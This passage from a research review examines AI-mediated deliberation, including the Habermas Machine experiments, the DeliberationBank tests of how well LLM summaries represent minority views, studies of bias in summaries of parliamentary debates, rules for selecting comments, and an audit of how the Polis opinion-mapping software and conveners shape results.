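Tessler and colleagues defined the minority in each group as the people on the less popular side of the question. To estimate how far each group statement leaned towards either side, they used a language model to turn every opinion and statement into a list of numbers, then measured where each text fell on a line between agreeing and disagreeing.

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. On a scale where the minority's opinions average 0 and the majority's average 100, the statement moved from 71 to 64. The researchers think the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision takes those objections into account.

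This result is evidence against the fear that an AI mediator will simply write down what most people think. But the revised statement leans towards the dissenters, so a council should not read it as the group's average opinion. That lean may be an advantage in a process meant to find something everyone can live with.

However, the measure is rough. The position of a participant's text on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly that person reported agreeing or disagreeing. The line also shows only the direction of an opinion, not the reasons for it. For example, if one member of a group opposes cameras near clinics, a statement that shifts from firm to cautious support for cameras may score as a concession even if it never mentions clinics. Researchers have found minority opinions under-represented in AI summaries of large sets of comments, and this kind of measure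 could miss such an omission.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the method on a more representative group, the researchers asked the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to find 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups.

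Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. On five of the nine questions, there was also some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
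| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. A government that asked these people about asylum before and after the sessions would have received opposite answers.

The second answer is not clearly better than the first. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and it lasted three hours, compared with 40 in Snohomish. Participants learned about other people's views mainly through statements written by the machine. Tessler and colleagues checked whether a slant in those statements explained the shifts and found no significant link. But they did not run a parallel assembly with human mediators, so another process might have moved the same people differently.

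### Approval as a measure of success

The machine is trained to produce statements that people endorse, and the experiments measure its success largely by endorsement. This favours statements that are hard to object to. Five residents who disagree completely about surveillance cameras might all endorse a statement that the city should balance safety with privacy, but the council would learn nothing from it. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but they warn in their reassessment that the same training could produce short, bland statements in large, diverse groups.

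The researchers also point out that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if the statement does not match their own view. Volpe's objection to making consensus the goal applies here too. Zaghouani concludes from such criticisms that participants should also be able to trace how a statement used their contributions and contest it. A convener could measure this by asking people to find their own argument in the statement or confirm that it is missing.

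Feelings of trust are weak evidence in a similar way. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether people accept a decision that goes against them, which political scientists call losers' consent. They randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to four groups. One group talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Another explored a map of other participants, arranged by predicted support for a policy, and could listen to recordings of people explaining their experiences. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

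Seeing the map raised people's trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and their self-reported understanding of it by 0.77, but did not measurably change their support for the policies. The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. The map raised trust less among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

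Such a map is a promising way for a council to explain an unpopular decision. But the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the map matched the decision. Supporters and opponents of the higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them, and both groups came to trust a majority that the researchers had arranged. Residents' trust in a process therefore does not show that the result reflects their views, and a dishonest convener could use the same map to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

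### Scale, prediction errors and sincerity

Tessler and colleagues list several conditions that their experiments did not test, including larger groups. Human mediators can still compete with an AI in groups of five, but nobody can easily check a statement based on 1,000 opinions or notice if it includes a view no participant expressed. The researchers suggest that a second AI system could criticise the draft, and say that both this idea and their plan for virtual tables need testing in real settings.

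The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some participants than for others, because LLMs can make more errors with people who write in non-standard English or another language. One such error could have changed the result of the five-person election. If the model had wrongly predicted the ranking A, B, C for the person who ranked B first, A would have beaten both B and C by three votes to two. The participants' own vote can correct this error only if B still reaches the shortlist.

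Fulay and colleagues give some idea of how common such errors might be. An LLM that read the transcripts of their long interviews predicted people's positions on the three proposals with 82% accuracy on average. The task and model differ from the Habermas Machine's, but at that rate, if errors were independent, a system would be right about all five members of a group only about 37% of the time. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predictions, which would also make the process easier to check.

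The method also depends on people writing what they really think. They have little reason not to when nothing is at stake, but if a statement decided where a homeless shelter went, a resident might exaggerate an objection to pull the revision further their way. The extra weight that critiques gave to minorities suggests that this could work. Tessler and colleagues call for research on such strategies, and other researchers have tested attacks on consensus statements. The reassessment also leaves open whether participants would act in good faith when the stakes are real, and whether people would still trust the machine after a political fight over its output.

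### Letting people talk to each other

AI can mediate while people talk to each other directly. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, in which Stanford University's online platform moderated live video discussions in groups of eight to ten. The software managed the speaking queue, encouraged people who had not spoken to join in, intervened when someone was uncivil and helped each group write questions for a panel of experts. The programme took about ten hours.

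The polls' control group did not deliberate at all, so the comparison can show the combined effect of the information, the discussion and the experts, but not the separate effect of the AI moderator. An earlier study of the same platform, which Tessler and colleagues cite, offers better evidence on the moderator. Participants rated the platform's discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, such as whether the group considered opposing arguments.

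AI can also add arguments to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot did this even when participants knew it was an AI. This could help a group whose members all think alike, but the convener would then have to distinguish the residents' arguments from the bot's.

### A simulated municipality

City planning is a more typical use for AI mediators than national controversies. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 people, about two thirds of them in the UK, to imagine living in a fictional city with a plan to redesign a street by adding bike lanes, trees and benches and removing some parking. The researchers built the plan into a three-dimensional model of central Lausanne, Switzerland.

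Participants first learned about the plan and wrote down what they remembered. They then talked to two AI agents, Flo and Gustavo. Flo used the project documents to answer factual questions, and Gustavo raised trade-offs and asked people to consider other perspectives. Finally, participants voted on the plan and could send comments to the simulated municipality.

The experiment randomised only how people received the information. One group of 95 watched immersive videos of a walk along the street, and the other 100 read text and looked at still images. The video group remembered more, and their comments to the municipality contained fewer personal concerns, such as the loss of parking. Both groups used the AI agents, so these differences are an effect of the videos and not of the agents. The two groups' votes did not differ, and approval of the plan's parts averaged 84%.

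In all but one exchange, the agents kept to the facts in the project documents. About 60% of participants found each agent moderately or very helpful, but some thought the agents were promoting the project. Participants' questions also showed that the documents left out the cost and the construction timetable. A city could run a trial like this before a consultation to find out what its own leaflet doesn't explain.

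Hausladen and colleagues treat the shift from personal concerns to community benefits as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on what the council needs to know. A shopkeeper's worry about parking points to a real drawback of the plan, and if the format leads fewer people to mention such drawbacks, the council may get a less complete account of what residents want. The researchers also contrast the friendly comments in their study with the mostly hostile ones about the real Lausanne project that inspired it. The format may explain part of the difference, but people commenting on the real project had reason to think it would affect them, while the participants were strangers in an online study about an imaginary street.

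### Who would take part

All these experiments began with people who had already agreed to participate. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied people's willingness to take part in the first place. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population, about 12 tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising comments or checking facts. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, three with a human in charge and three with an AI, and said how interested they would be in taking part.

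When a human did the task, 47.4% were willing to take part. When an AI did it, 40.0% were, about one-sixth fewer. The share who expected a good deliberation also fell, from 56.9% to 47.5%. Of the 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run format, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred human contact.

People particularly disliked the use of AI to summarise, structure arguments and combine opinions, the tasks its supporters most recommend it for. They were about as happy with AI fact-checking as with human fact-checking. This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who considered AI less suited to checking facts than to processing arguments.

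The loss was larger among people who saw high risks in AI, while those who saw large benefits were as willing to join an AI-run process as a human-run one, or more so. Suppose that half of a city's residents are worried about AI, and that 30% of them accept an invitation compared with 50% of the others. Worried residents would then make up only 37.5% of the participants. The researchers found that this divide cuts across demographic lines such as education, so balancing participants by the usual demographics would not correct it. The problem is worst when a city uses AI to ask residents how it should use AI, because the residents more likely to decline are the ones whose objections are most relevant.

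Newer surveys suggest that the reluctance extends beyond deliberation. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 83% of respondents living in Germany said they would probably join a traditional survey panel, compared with 69% for one that combined humans and AI. They were more willing when the data were not sensitive, the AI had little autonomy and the pay was good, all of which a convener can influence. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) also reports penalties for AI in the United States and the UK. That experiment, which aimed to recruit 1,800 people in each country, studied political campaigns that contact voters to inform or persuade them, so it is only indirect evidence about a city's consultation.

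These findings are compatible with the warm reactions of people who have used an AI mediator. After the Habermas Machine sessions, participants often said they liked the process, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they were paid volunteers who had already joined. The German respondents were reacting to a description, as most residents would be when invited, and they might change their minds if they took part.

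Survey answers are also a weak guide to whether people will give up an evening. In the German study, neither income nor having young children made a significant difference to people's willingness to take part, probably because they could say yes to a hypothetical invitation without spending any time or money. A city could get better evidence by randomising its real invitations, so that half say an AI will draft the group's statements and half say a person will, and then comparing who turns up.

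## Tests of whether AI summaries represent what people said

Someone has to turn what residents wrote into something a council can read. If an AI does this, councillors may see a three-page summary instead of 5,000 comments, and few people will ever compare the summary with the comments.

Suppose 100 residents comment on a proposed night bus. Seventy want it, 20 oppose it because of noise, and 10 would support it only if the city lit the stops. A summary can omit the condition about lighting. It can distort the views of those 10 people by counting them as opponents. It can create a false balance by giving the two sides equal space, leading the council to think the city is evenly split. Or it can include invented content, such as a demand for lower fares that nobody made.

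Each type of failure needs its own check. A checker can find invented content by looking for each of the summary's claims in the comments. To find omissions, the checker must start from the comments, which is far more work because there are so many of them. Detecting false balance requires counting how many comments take each side.

### DeliberationBank

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure how well LLMs summarize people's opinions. They collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

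Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, six people to each. Every rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored one summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality: whether it gives a balanced view of the issue.
- Policy approval: whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

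The raters had not written any of the summarized comments, so their scores show whether a summary covered views like theirs, not whether it reported a particular comment correctly.

Having people compare every opinion with every summary would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model on 80% of the human ratings. The model takes an opinion and a summary and predicts the four scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used it to test 18 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on samples of 10 to 300 opinions. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may write better summaries.

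Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, and the leading models were nearly level. Scores rose as the sample grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off, so the models made little use of the additional opinions. A city would still have reason to read more than 100 comments, because a concern that one resident in 500 shares would probably not appear in a sample that small.

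Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found that a comment's place in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. This contradicts their introduction, which lists sensitivity to order among the findings. Their abstract also mentions bias from the order of the comments as a risk.

### How minority opinions fared

For two of the questions, on the Trump administration's tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and had the models summarise them all. They then compared minority opinions with the rest, using two definitions of a minority.

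For the first, participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and those who said yes formed the minority. For the second, software compared the opinions' meanings and picked out the 10% that differed most from the opinions closest to them. On tariffs, it did this separately for supporters, opponents and neutral people, so it found unusual reasons and not just unpopular conclusions.

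Minority opinions scored lower on representativeness under both definitions. The last column of this table converts the gaps into points on the raters' scale of 1 to 5.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Gap on the judge's scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-described minority, AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
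| Unusual opinions, tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual opinions, AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Opinions picked at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |

The random picks served as a control, with the same proportions as the unusual opinions and the rest. Their gap was near zero, so the difference in group size did not produce the result.

A gap of 0.08 is noticeable but far from total exclusion. It would appear if about two thirds of the minority each rated the summary one step lower, for example "neutral" instead of "slightly good". It is also slightly larger than the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The same average gap could mean that everyone in the minority finds their view slightly underrepresented, or that most are satisfied while a few find nothing of what they wrote.

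Better models alone may not solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues extended the second definition to all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036, and every model, from the smallest to the largest, had a gap between 0.031 and 0.040. But the researchers gave the models only a short, general request for an overall summary. The results show what a city would get by default, and more careful instructions might produce better summaries.

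These gaps are also uncertain because they are based on scores from the trained judge, not from the people who wrote the opinions, and the judge's representativeness scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings. People who described themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, and the judge may give hesitant comments low scores whatever the summary contains. The random control cannot rule this out. The most direct test would be to show the summary to people in the minority and ask whether it represents their views.

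The two definitions also pick out different people. Fewer than 10% of those in either group were in both. One person who considered their opinion a minority view wrote that they were not sure what tariffs would do and that more data was needed, which many others thought too. The software flagged someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha and someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, though neither saw their opinion as unusual. People are often poor judges of how rare their ideas are, so the first definition, which relies on people feeling alone in their opinion, can miss the rare content that the second identifies.

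A city may instead want to know whether the summary includes the views of disabled residents or of people in one neighbourhood, who might write ordinary comments and feel typical. It would have to name those groups in advance, check them separately, and decide how much space a small group deserves. Justified representation entitles a group to representation only above a certain size, but DeliberationBank sets no such threshold, so the gap alone doesn't show which views the models should have included.

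### Using one model to check another

To test whether a city could use a second LLM to grade its summaries, Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose LLMs the same rating tasks as people. Without worked examples, no model's ratings had a correlation with people's above 0.4 on any measure, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Averaged over the measures, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20, compared with 0.48 for the specially trained judge. Five worked examples raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.42 on representativeness, but it reached only 0.12 on informativeness.

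Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, since two residents can reasonably give the same summary different scores. But at a correlation of 0.4, the AI's scores account for only 16% of the variation in people's scores. A high score from a second model is therefore poor evidence that residents would think the summary represents their views.

Using a specially trained judge instead is also risky. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Almost every question a city asks about its own streets will also be new to the judge. The judge may be more useful for choosing between models, because it ranked five in roughly the same order as people did, but five is a small sample.

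Zaghouani recommends having human raters check individual passages. This need not be expensive, since two members of staff could check in an afternoon whether a summary includes the points made in a random sample of 50 comments. If the summary leaves out the point of one comment in ten, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of the omitted comments.

### Summaries of parliamentary debates

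AI is a better checker when the task is narrow. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had one model extract everything that a debate summary attributed to a given speaker. Three experts checked the extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers then measured how closely each extract matched the original speech.

The researchers needed this method because standard measures can miss serious errors. In their invented example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72 on a common measure of similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the swapped version fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

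The method also separates two kinds of bias. Inclusion bias means that summaries systematically leave out more of what some groups say. Hallucination bias means that summaries systematically misrepresent some groups or attribute to them things they did not say. A group can be affected by one without the other, and the two have different remedies.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. They tested five models, again all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Three things affected how well a summary represented a speaker.

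Speaking order had the largest effect. The Claude models favoured people who spoke early, while the small models favoured those who spoke late and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. DeliberationBank found no order effect, but it tested different models on short, anonymous comments, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. If a model skips one such comment, another further down the list may make the same point, but no other speech can replace one by a named politician.

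The Claude models also represented speeches in languages other than English less accurately. This was true even when they worked from official English translations, possibly because the translators had often gone through a third language and lost some of the content. The researchers' similarity measure may also work less well for smaller languages, so part of the gap may be measurement error. Still, a city that takes comments in several languages has good reason to check how accurate the summaries are for each language.

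Political affiliation also had an effect, as summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties said. This was mainly inclusion bias. The summaries left out more of the other parties' arguments but did not particularly misreport them, so someone who checked only the claims in a summary would find little wrong with it.

The researchers tried the simplest remedy, telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but it did not reduce the bias from speaking order and made GPT-5's summaries less accurate. A slower procedure worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the material under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. This substantially reduced the order bias in every model, although three of the five summarised the earliest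 speakers somewhat less accurately. It did not remove the differences by language or party. In Phi-4, the advantage for left-of-centre parties became measurable only after the new procedure stopped the model from leaving out so many speakers.

### Choosing real statements

A convener can avoid invented content by printing a selection of residents' own statements. The selection can still leave people out, so how well it represents residents depends on how the convener chooses the statements.

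*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar choice in 12 sessions of deliberative polls, where participants proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator picked 7 to 11 of them. The researchers looked for the largest group of participants who would all have preferred the same omitted question to any the moderator picked. They divided the group's size by n/k, the threshold for justified representation, where n is the number of participants and k is the number of questions picked. A score above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve a question did not get one.

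The moderators' choices scored above 1 in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst session, 293 people took part and the experts heard 11 questions, so a group of about 27 people deserved one. The moderator's choices scored 2.23, which means that a group of about 60 people deserved a question but didn't get one. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote new questions to summarise the participants' own, the largest such group averaged about 28 people. It fell to seven when a program instead chose the most representative set of the participants' questions.

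On average, GPT-4o's questions did better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. The researchers also generated 100 sets of questions per session and compared the best one with the best selection of real questions. The generated set did better in three sessions, tied in three and did worse in six, including all four sessions with more than 100 people. This is encouraging for cities, because residents' own words gave the better result in large sessions, where cities most need help.

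But De and colleagues inferred which questions each participant preferred from how similar they were to the one the participant had proposed, rather than asking directly. The program that chose the questions used the same measure of similarity as the test, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers scored its choices with other measures, the results were often worse but always below 1.

### How the rule changes the report

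A convener who decides to print real statements must still pick a rule for choosing them. The web page *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County* applies 11 such rules to a single Polis poll with 896 comments, in which residents of that part of Kentucky said what would make it a better place to live. This poll is separate from the much larger 2025 conversation that an AI tool called Sensemaker summarised. The page compares the results mainly by popularity, the total number of approvals that the chosen comments received, and inclusion, the percentage of participants who approved at least one of those comments.

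In the earlier example of 100 residents divided over cameras, three of these rules can give different results if a report has room for only four statements. Sixty residents approve four statements in favour of cameras, 25 approve only the statement about keeping cameras away from clinics, and 15 approve only a ban.

| Rule | Statements chosen | Popularity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting: take the most approved | Four in favour | 240 | 60% |
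| Proportional approval voting: each further statement a person approves counts for less | Three in favour, one on clinics | 205 | 85% |
| Chamberlin–Courant: include as many people as possible | Two in favour, one on clinics, one for a ban | 160 | 100% |

The votes are the same in each row, but a council that read the first report would see no opposition, while one that read the third might think half the city had doubts. None of the three rules is a mistake, but the convener should announce its choice of rule before the votes come in and print the number of supporters beside each statement.

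Hafid and colleagues compared rules for choosing which statements to include in a report, using real opinions about the right to protest. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular statements left at least as many people without a statement they approved of as choosing at random did. Proportional rules had the clearest advantage when the report had room for only two or three statements. A "bridging" rule, which favors statements that every political group supports, performed better than choosing by popularity but worse than the proportional rules. It also requires the convener to know each participant's politics, which many residents might prefer not to tell their city.

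These rules work best when everyone has voted on everything, which rarely happens online. In a Taiwanese discussion of ridesharing on Polis, the average participant voted on about 11 of 197 comments, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). Remesh, the platform that supplied the opinions about protest, uses a model to predict the missing votes, so any guarantee of proportionality depends on how accurate those predictions are. Hafid and colleagues found similar results in a second dataset with no missing votes, but they have not tried the rules in a live consultation.

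*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the rule for selecting comments matters to participants. In a randomised trial, a nationally representative sample judged how well three kinds of summary represented their concerns. The first used Polis's own method, which picks comments from each group of voters. The second used a rule from social choice theory designed to represent every perspective, and the third tried to avoid contradictions among the comments shown for each perspective. The social-choice summaries consistently scored higher than those from Polis. Unlike a score from an AI judge, this result reflects what people thought of the summaries, but a person may feel well represented by a summary that misleads the council about everyone else. All three methods select existing comments, so the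 trial does not show how they compare with summaries written by an LLM.

### Tracing claims and approving the text

Some reports need continuous prose, for example to explain how residents' reasons fit together. Zaghouani proposes software that links each clause of such a text to the contributions behind it. Similar wording alone is weak evidence of a link, so the software would also remove a contribution, generate the clause again and check whether it changed. Participants could then look up which contributions support a clause, or whether and how their own were used.

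In Zaghouani's invented example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not the wheelchair-accessible vehicles those 12 asked for. One of them challenges the clause, the software offers three other wordings, and the participant picks one. Each person could make at least three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups could make more.

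Links of this kind are a good defence against invented content, because a clause with no source stands out, but they are less effective against omission. Every clause in a summary can have an excellent source while the summary leaves out hundreds of comments, so the software must also list the contributions that influenced no part of it. Detailed links may also discourage people from speaking frankly about sensitive matters if others can work out who wrote what.

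Zaghouani has specified this system but not tested it. He estimates that computing would cost about $80 for 5,000 participants and $800 for 50,000. Staff time would be the tighter limit, at about four hours for the smaller group and more than 24 for the larger one.

In the last step of the proposal, ratification, a random group of participants reviews the draft, the convener revises it, and everyone votes on the final text, with a minimum turnout. This lets people reject a bad summary, which a better model or selection rule would not. But small groups have little protection in an overall vote. If the statement on transport had left out wheelchair access, it could still have passed with 94% approval while all 12 people who raised the subject voted against it. The convener could reveal this problem by reporting the vote separately for each opinion group.

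## What 119 Polis conversations show about opinion mapping

A council can avoid some of the risks of an AI summary by using opinion mapping, which counts votes instead. Polis, an opinion-mapping tool dating from 2012, does not interpret the text, so it cannot misquote anyone. But people still choose the statements, and the software selects which ones each participant sees and sorts participants into groups.

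### From a question to a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method they helped to develop. A conversation goes through these steps:

1. The convener writes a question and some opening statements, called seed statements.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement.
3. Participants can add short statements of their own for others to vote on.
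4. The convener moderates these additions. Under strict moderation, nobody sees a new statement until the convener accepts it. Otherwise it goes out at once, and the convener can remove it later.
5. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0.
6. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together.
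7. It divides the people on the map into groups, then lists the statements that set each group apart and those that every group supports.

The table has many gaps because most people vote on only some of the statements. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. This pulls people who voted little towards the centre of the map, so the software then multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements, this doubles the distance. The software generally leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

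To draw the map, the software finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then a second direction that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that these axes do not stand for any particular statement. They also leave out much of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese conversation about the ride-hailing company Uber, they captured 22% and 6.2% of it, so the map left out more than 70%.

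The software then tries dividing people into two, three, four or five groups and picks the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. To find statements that unite the groups, it estimates each group's rate of agreement and multiplies the rates together. Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 66% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement supported by 60% of each group has 60% support overall but scores 0.36. Multiplying the rates protects a minority from being outvoted, provided the software identifies it as a group.

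### Which statement comes next

The software picks each participant's next statement at random from those they have not voted on, but it gives some statements a better chance than others. For a statement with A agree votes, P passes and S votes of all kinds, it calculates:

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a is roughly the share of voters who agree and p the share who pass. E, the statement's extremity, is larger for statements that separate people on the map. The last factor gives new statements higher priority, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. A statement's chance of coming next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant could still see.

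In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) points out that this formula treats agreement and disagreement differently. If two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, all agreeing with the first and all disagreeing with the second, a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The other factors are equal, so the ratio is 11 to 1, which becomes 121 to 1 when squared. With 30 votes each, the squared ratio is 961 to 1.

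The first few votes therefore strongly affect a new statement's priority. If extremity stays the same, three agree votes roughly triple it, three disagree votes cut it to a fifth, and three passes cut it to about an eightieth. Priority also depends on which side of an issue the statement takes. Suppose eight of ten residents want the city to remove its surveillance cameras. "The city should remove its cameras" gets eight agree votes, and "The city should keep its cameras" gets two. Both results reflect the same opinion, but at equal extremity the first statement has nine times the priority.

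The developers chose this weighting to focus people's limited time on statements that might build consensus or help place voters on the map, and the extremity factor does favour divisive statements. The weighting makes little difference in a short conversation where people vote on nearly everything, and matters most in a long one, where many people leave before they reach the statements at the back of the queue.

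The formula has not always applied. Before January 2018, every statement had an equal chance. A programming error had the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026, so conveners who relied on the published description in those 16 months got a different process.

### Gelauff's audit

Polis users range from Austria's national climate assembly to the AI company Anthropic, which used it to collect rules for a language model. Nobody keeps a full list of Polis conversations, because anyone can run the software on their own server. Gelauff, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, searched the web for exported data and found 329 sets of files. Gelauff then removed duplicates, demonstrations and one almost empty conversation, and added one from a spreadsheet, which left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes.

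Gelauff then excluded 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear period of voting, two with suspicious votes and six others. The remaining 119 conversations had a median of 332 participants and 128 statements and lasted a median of 11 days.

The sample includes only Polis conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, so it is not random. One Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, and a single conversation by Aufstehen, a German political movement, supplied about 29% of all participants. The exact percentages could easily differ in other conversations, and without an experiment the data cannot show what caused people's behaviour. But the study can show what the software does and how widely conveners' choices vary.

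Polis always sorts participants into between two and five groups, so it would divide a city in two even if its residents agreed on almost everything. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had exactly two. A headline about "two camps" may describe a real division, or it may reflect the software's minimum.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the groups from the exported data. When new votes arrive, the software updates its previous map instead of starting over, so the groups depend on earlier versions of the map, but the export contains only the final state. When Gelauff applied the same limits to the final votes without this history, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff argues only that the same votes can produce both numbers, not that the new ones are better.

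This affects the list of shared opinions as well as the picture. Suppose a statement has 80% support in each of two groups, which gives it a high score of 0.64. If the opponents in one group are 60 people who vote alike, a different grouping might separate them from the rest. The statement's score would then drop to about 0.01, even though nobody had changed their vote. An outsider can check how many people supported a Polis statement, but not why the software scored it as uniting the groups.

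### What the convener controls

The convener chooses the question, writes the seed statements, decides who hears about the conversation and can remove anything participants add. In the 119 conversations, the median convener wrote 23 seed statements before voting began. Seed statements made up 17.6% of the final set in the median conversation and 77% in the most heavily seeded one. Conveners also added statements during 61% of the conversations.

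Participants were less likely to agree with conveners' seed statements than with one another's statements. A majority supported 70.1% of the seeds that had enough votes to judge, compared with 84.2% of participants' statements. This may be because conveners are more willing to include provocative statements, which can help reveal real differences. The gap also means that a convener can make a community look more or less united by changing the mix of statements.

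Moderation gives the convener even more power. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements and made no decision on another 17%. The rates depend on the counting method, as this table shows. Gelauff separated conversations in which people could vote on most of the available statements from those with too many statements to finish.

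| | Short enough to finish | Too long to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Participants' statements rejected, all conversations combined | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Participants' statements rejected, median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |
| Share of available statements the median participant voted on | 93% | 15% |
| Votes by the median participant in the first session | 33 | 27 |

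The combined rates are higher than the medians because many statements were rejected in some large conversations. A city that reports only the number of statements "submitted by residents" could therefore be hiding that few of them reached other residents.

Rejecting a statement is not necessarily censorship, since many submissions are duplicates, off topic or impossible to understand. Gelauff looked at 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before conveners removed them. Compared with other statements in the same conversations, their share of pass votes was 6.7 percentage points higher, but their share of disagree votes was not significantly higher. That pattern fits conveners removing unclear statements more than unpopular ones. But there are no votes on the statements that strict moderators rejected before participants saw them, and a biased convener would do the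 most damage at that stage.

Participants do not learn whether the convener accepted their statement. Conveners can't edit statements, so to correct the wording they must reject the original and submit a new version. In 26 of the 70 conversations that Gelauff could check, at least one of the convener's statements closely resembled one a participant had submitted earlier. The data do not record which statement replaced which, so a resident could not easily prove that a convener had softened a complaint.

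Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" who try not to introduce bias. A city with a stake in the answer should let residents check the moderation for themselves. It could publish its moderation rules beforehand and later release every rejected statement with a reason, except where that would reveal personal information or repeat abuse.

### Four minutes of voting

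The median participant's first session lasted 239 seconds and included 28 votes, which is less than ten seconds per statement. People took about 10% longer when they disagreed with the majority, but the difference came from brief hesitations rather than long reflection. Only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement.

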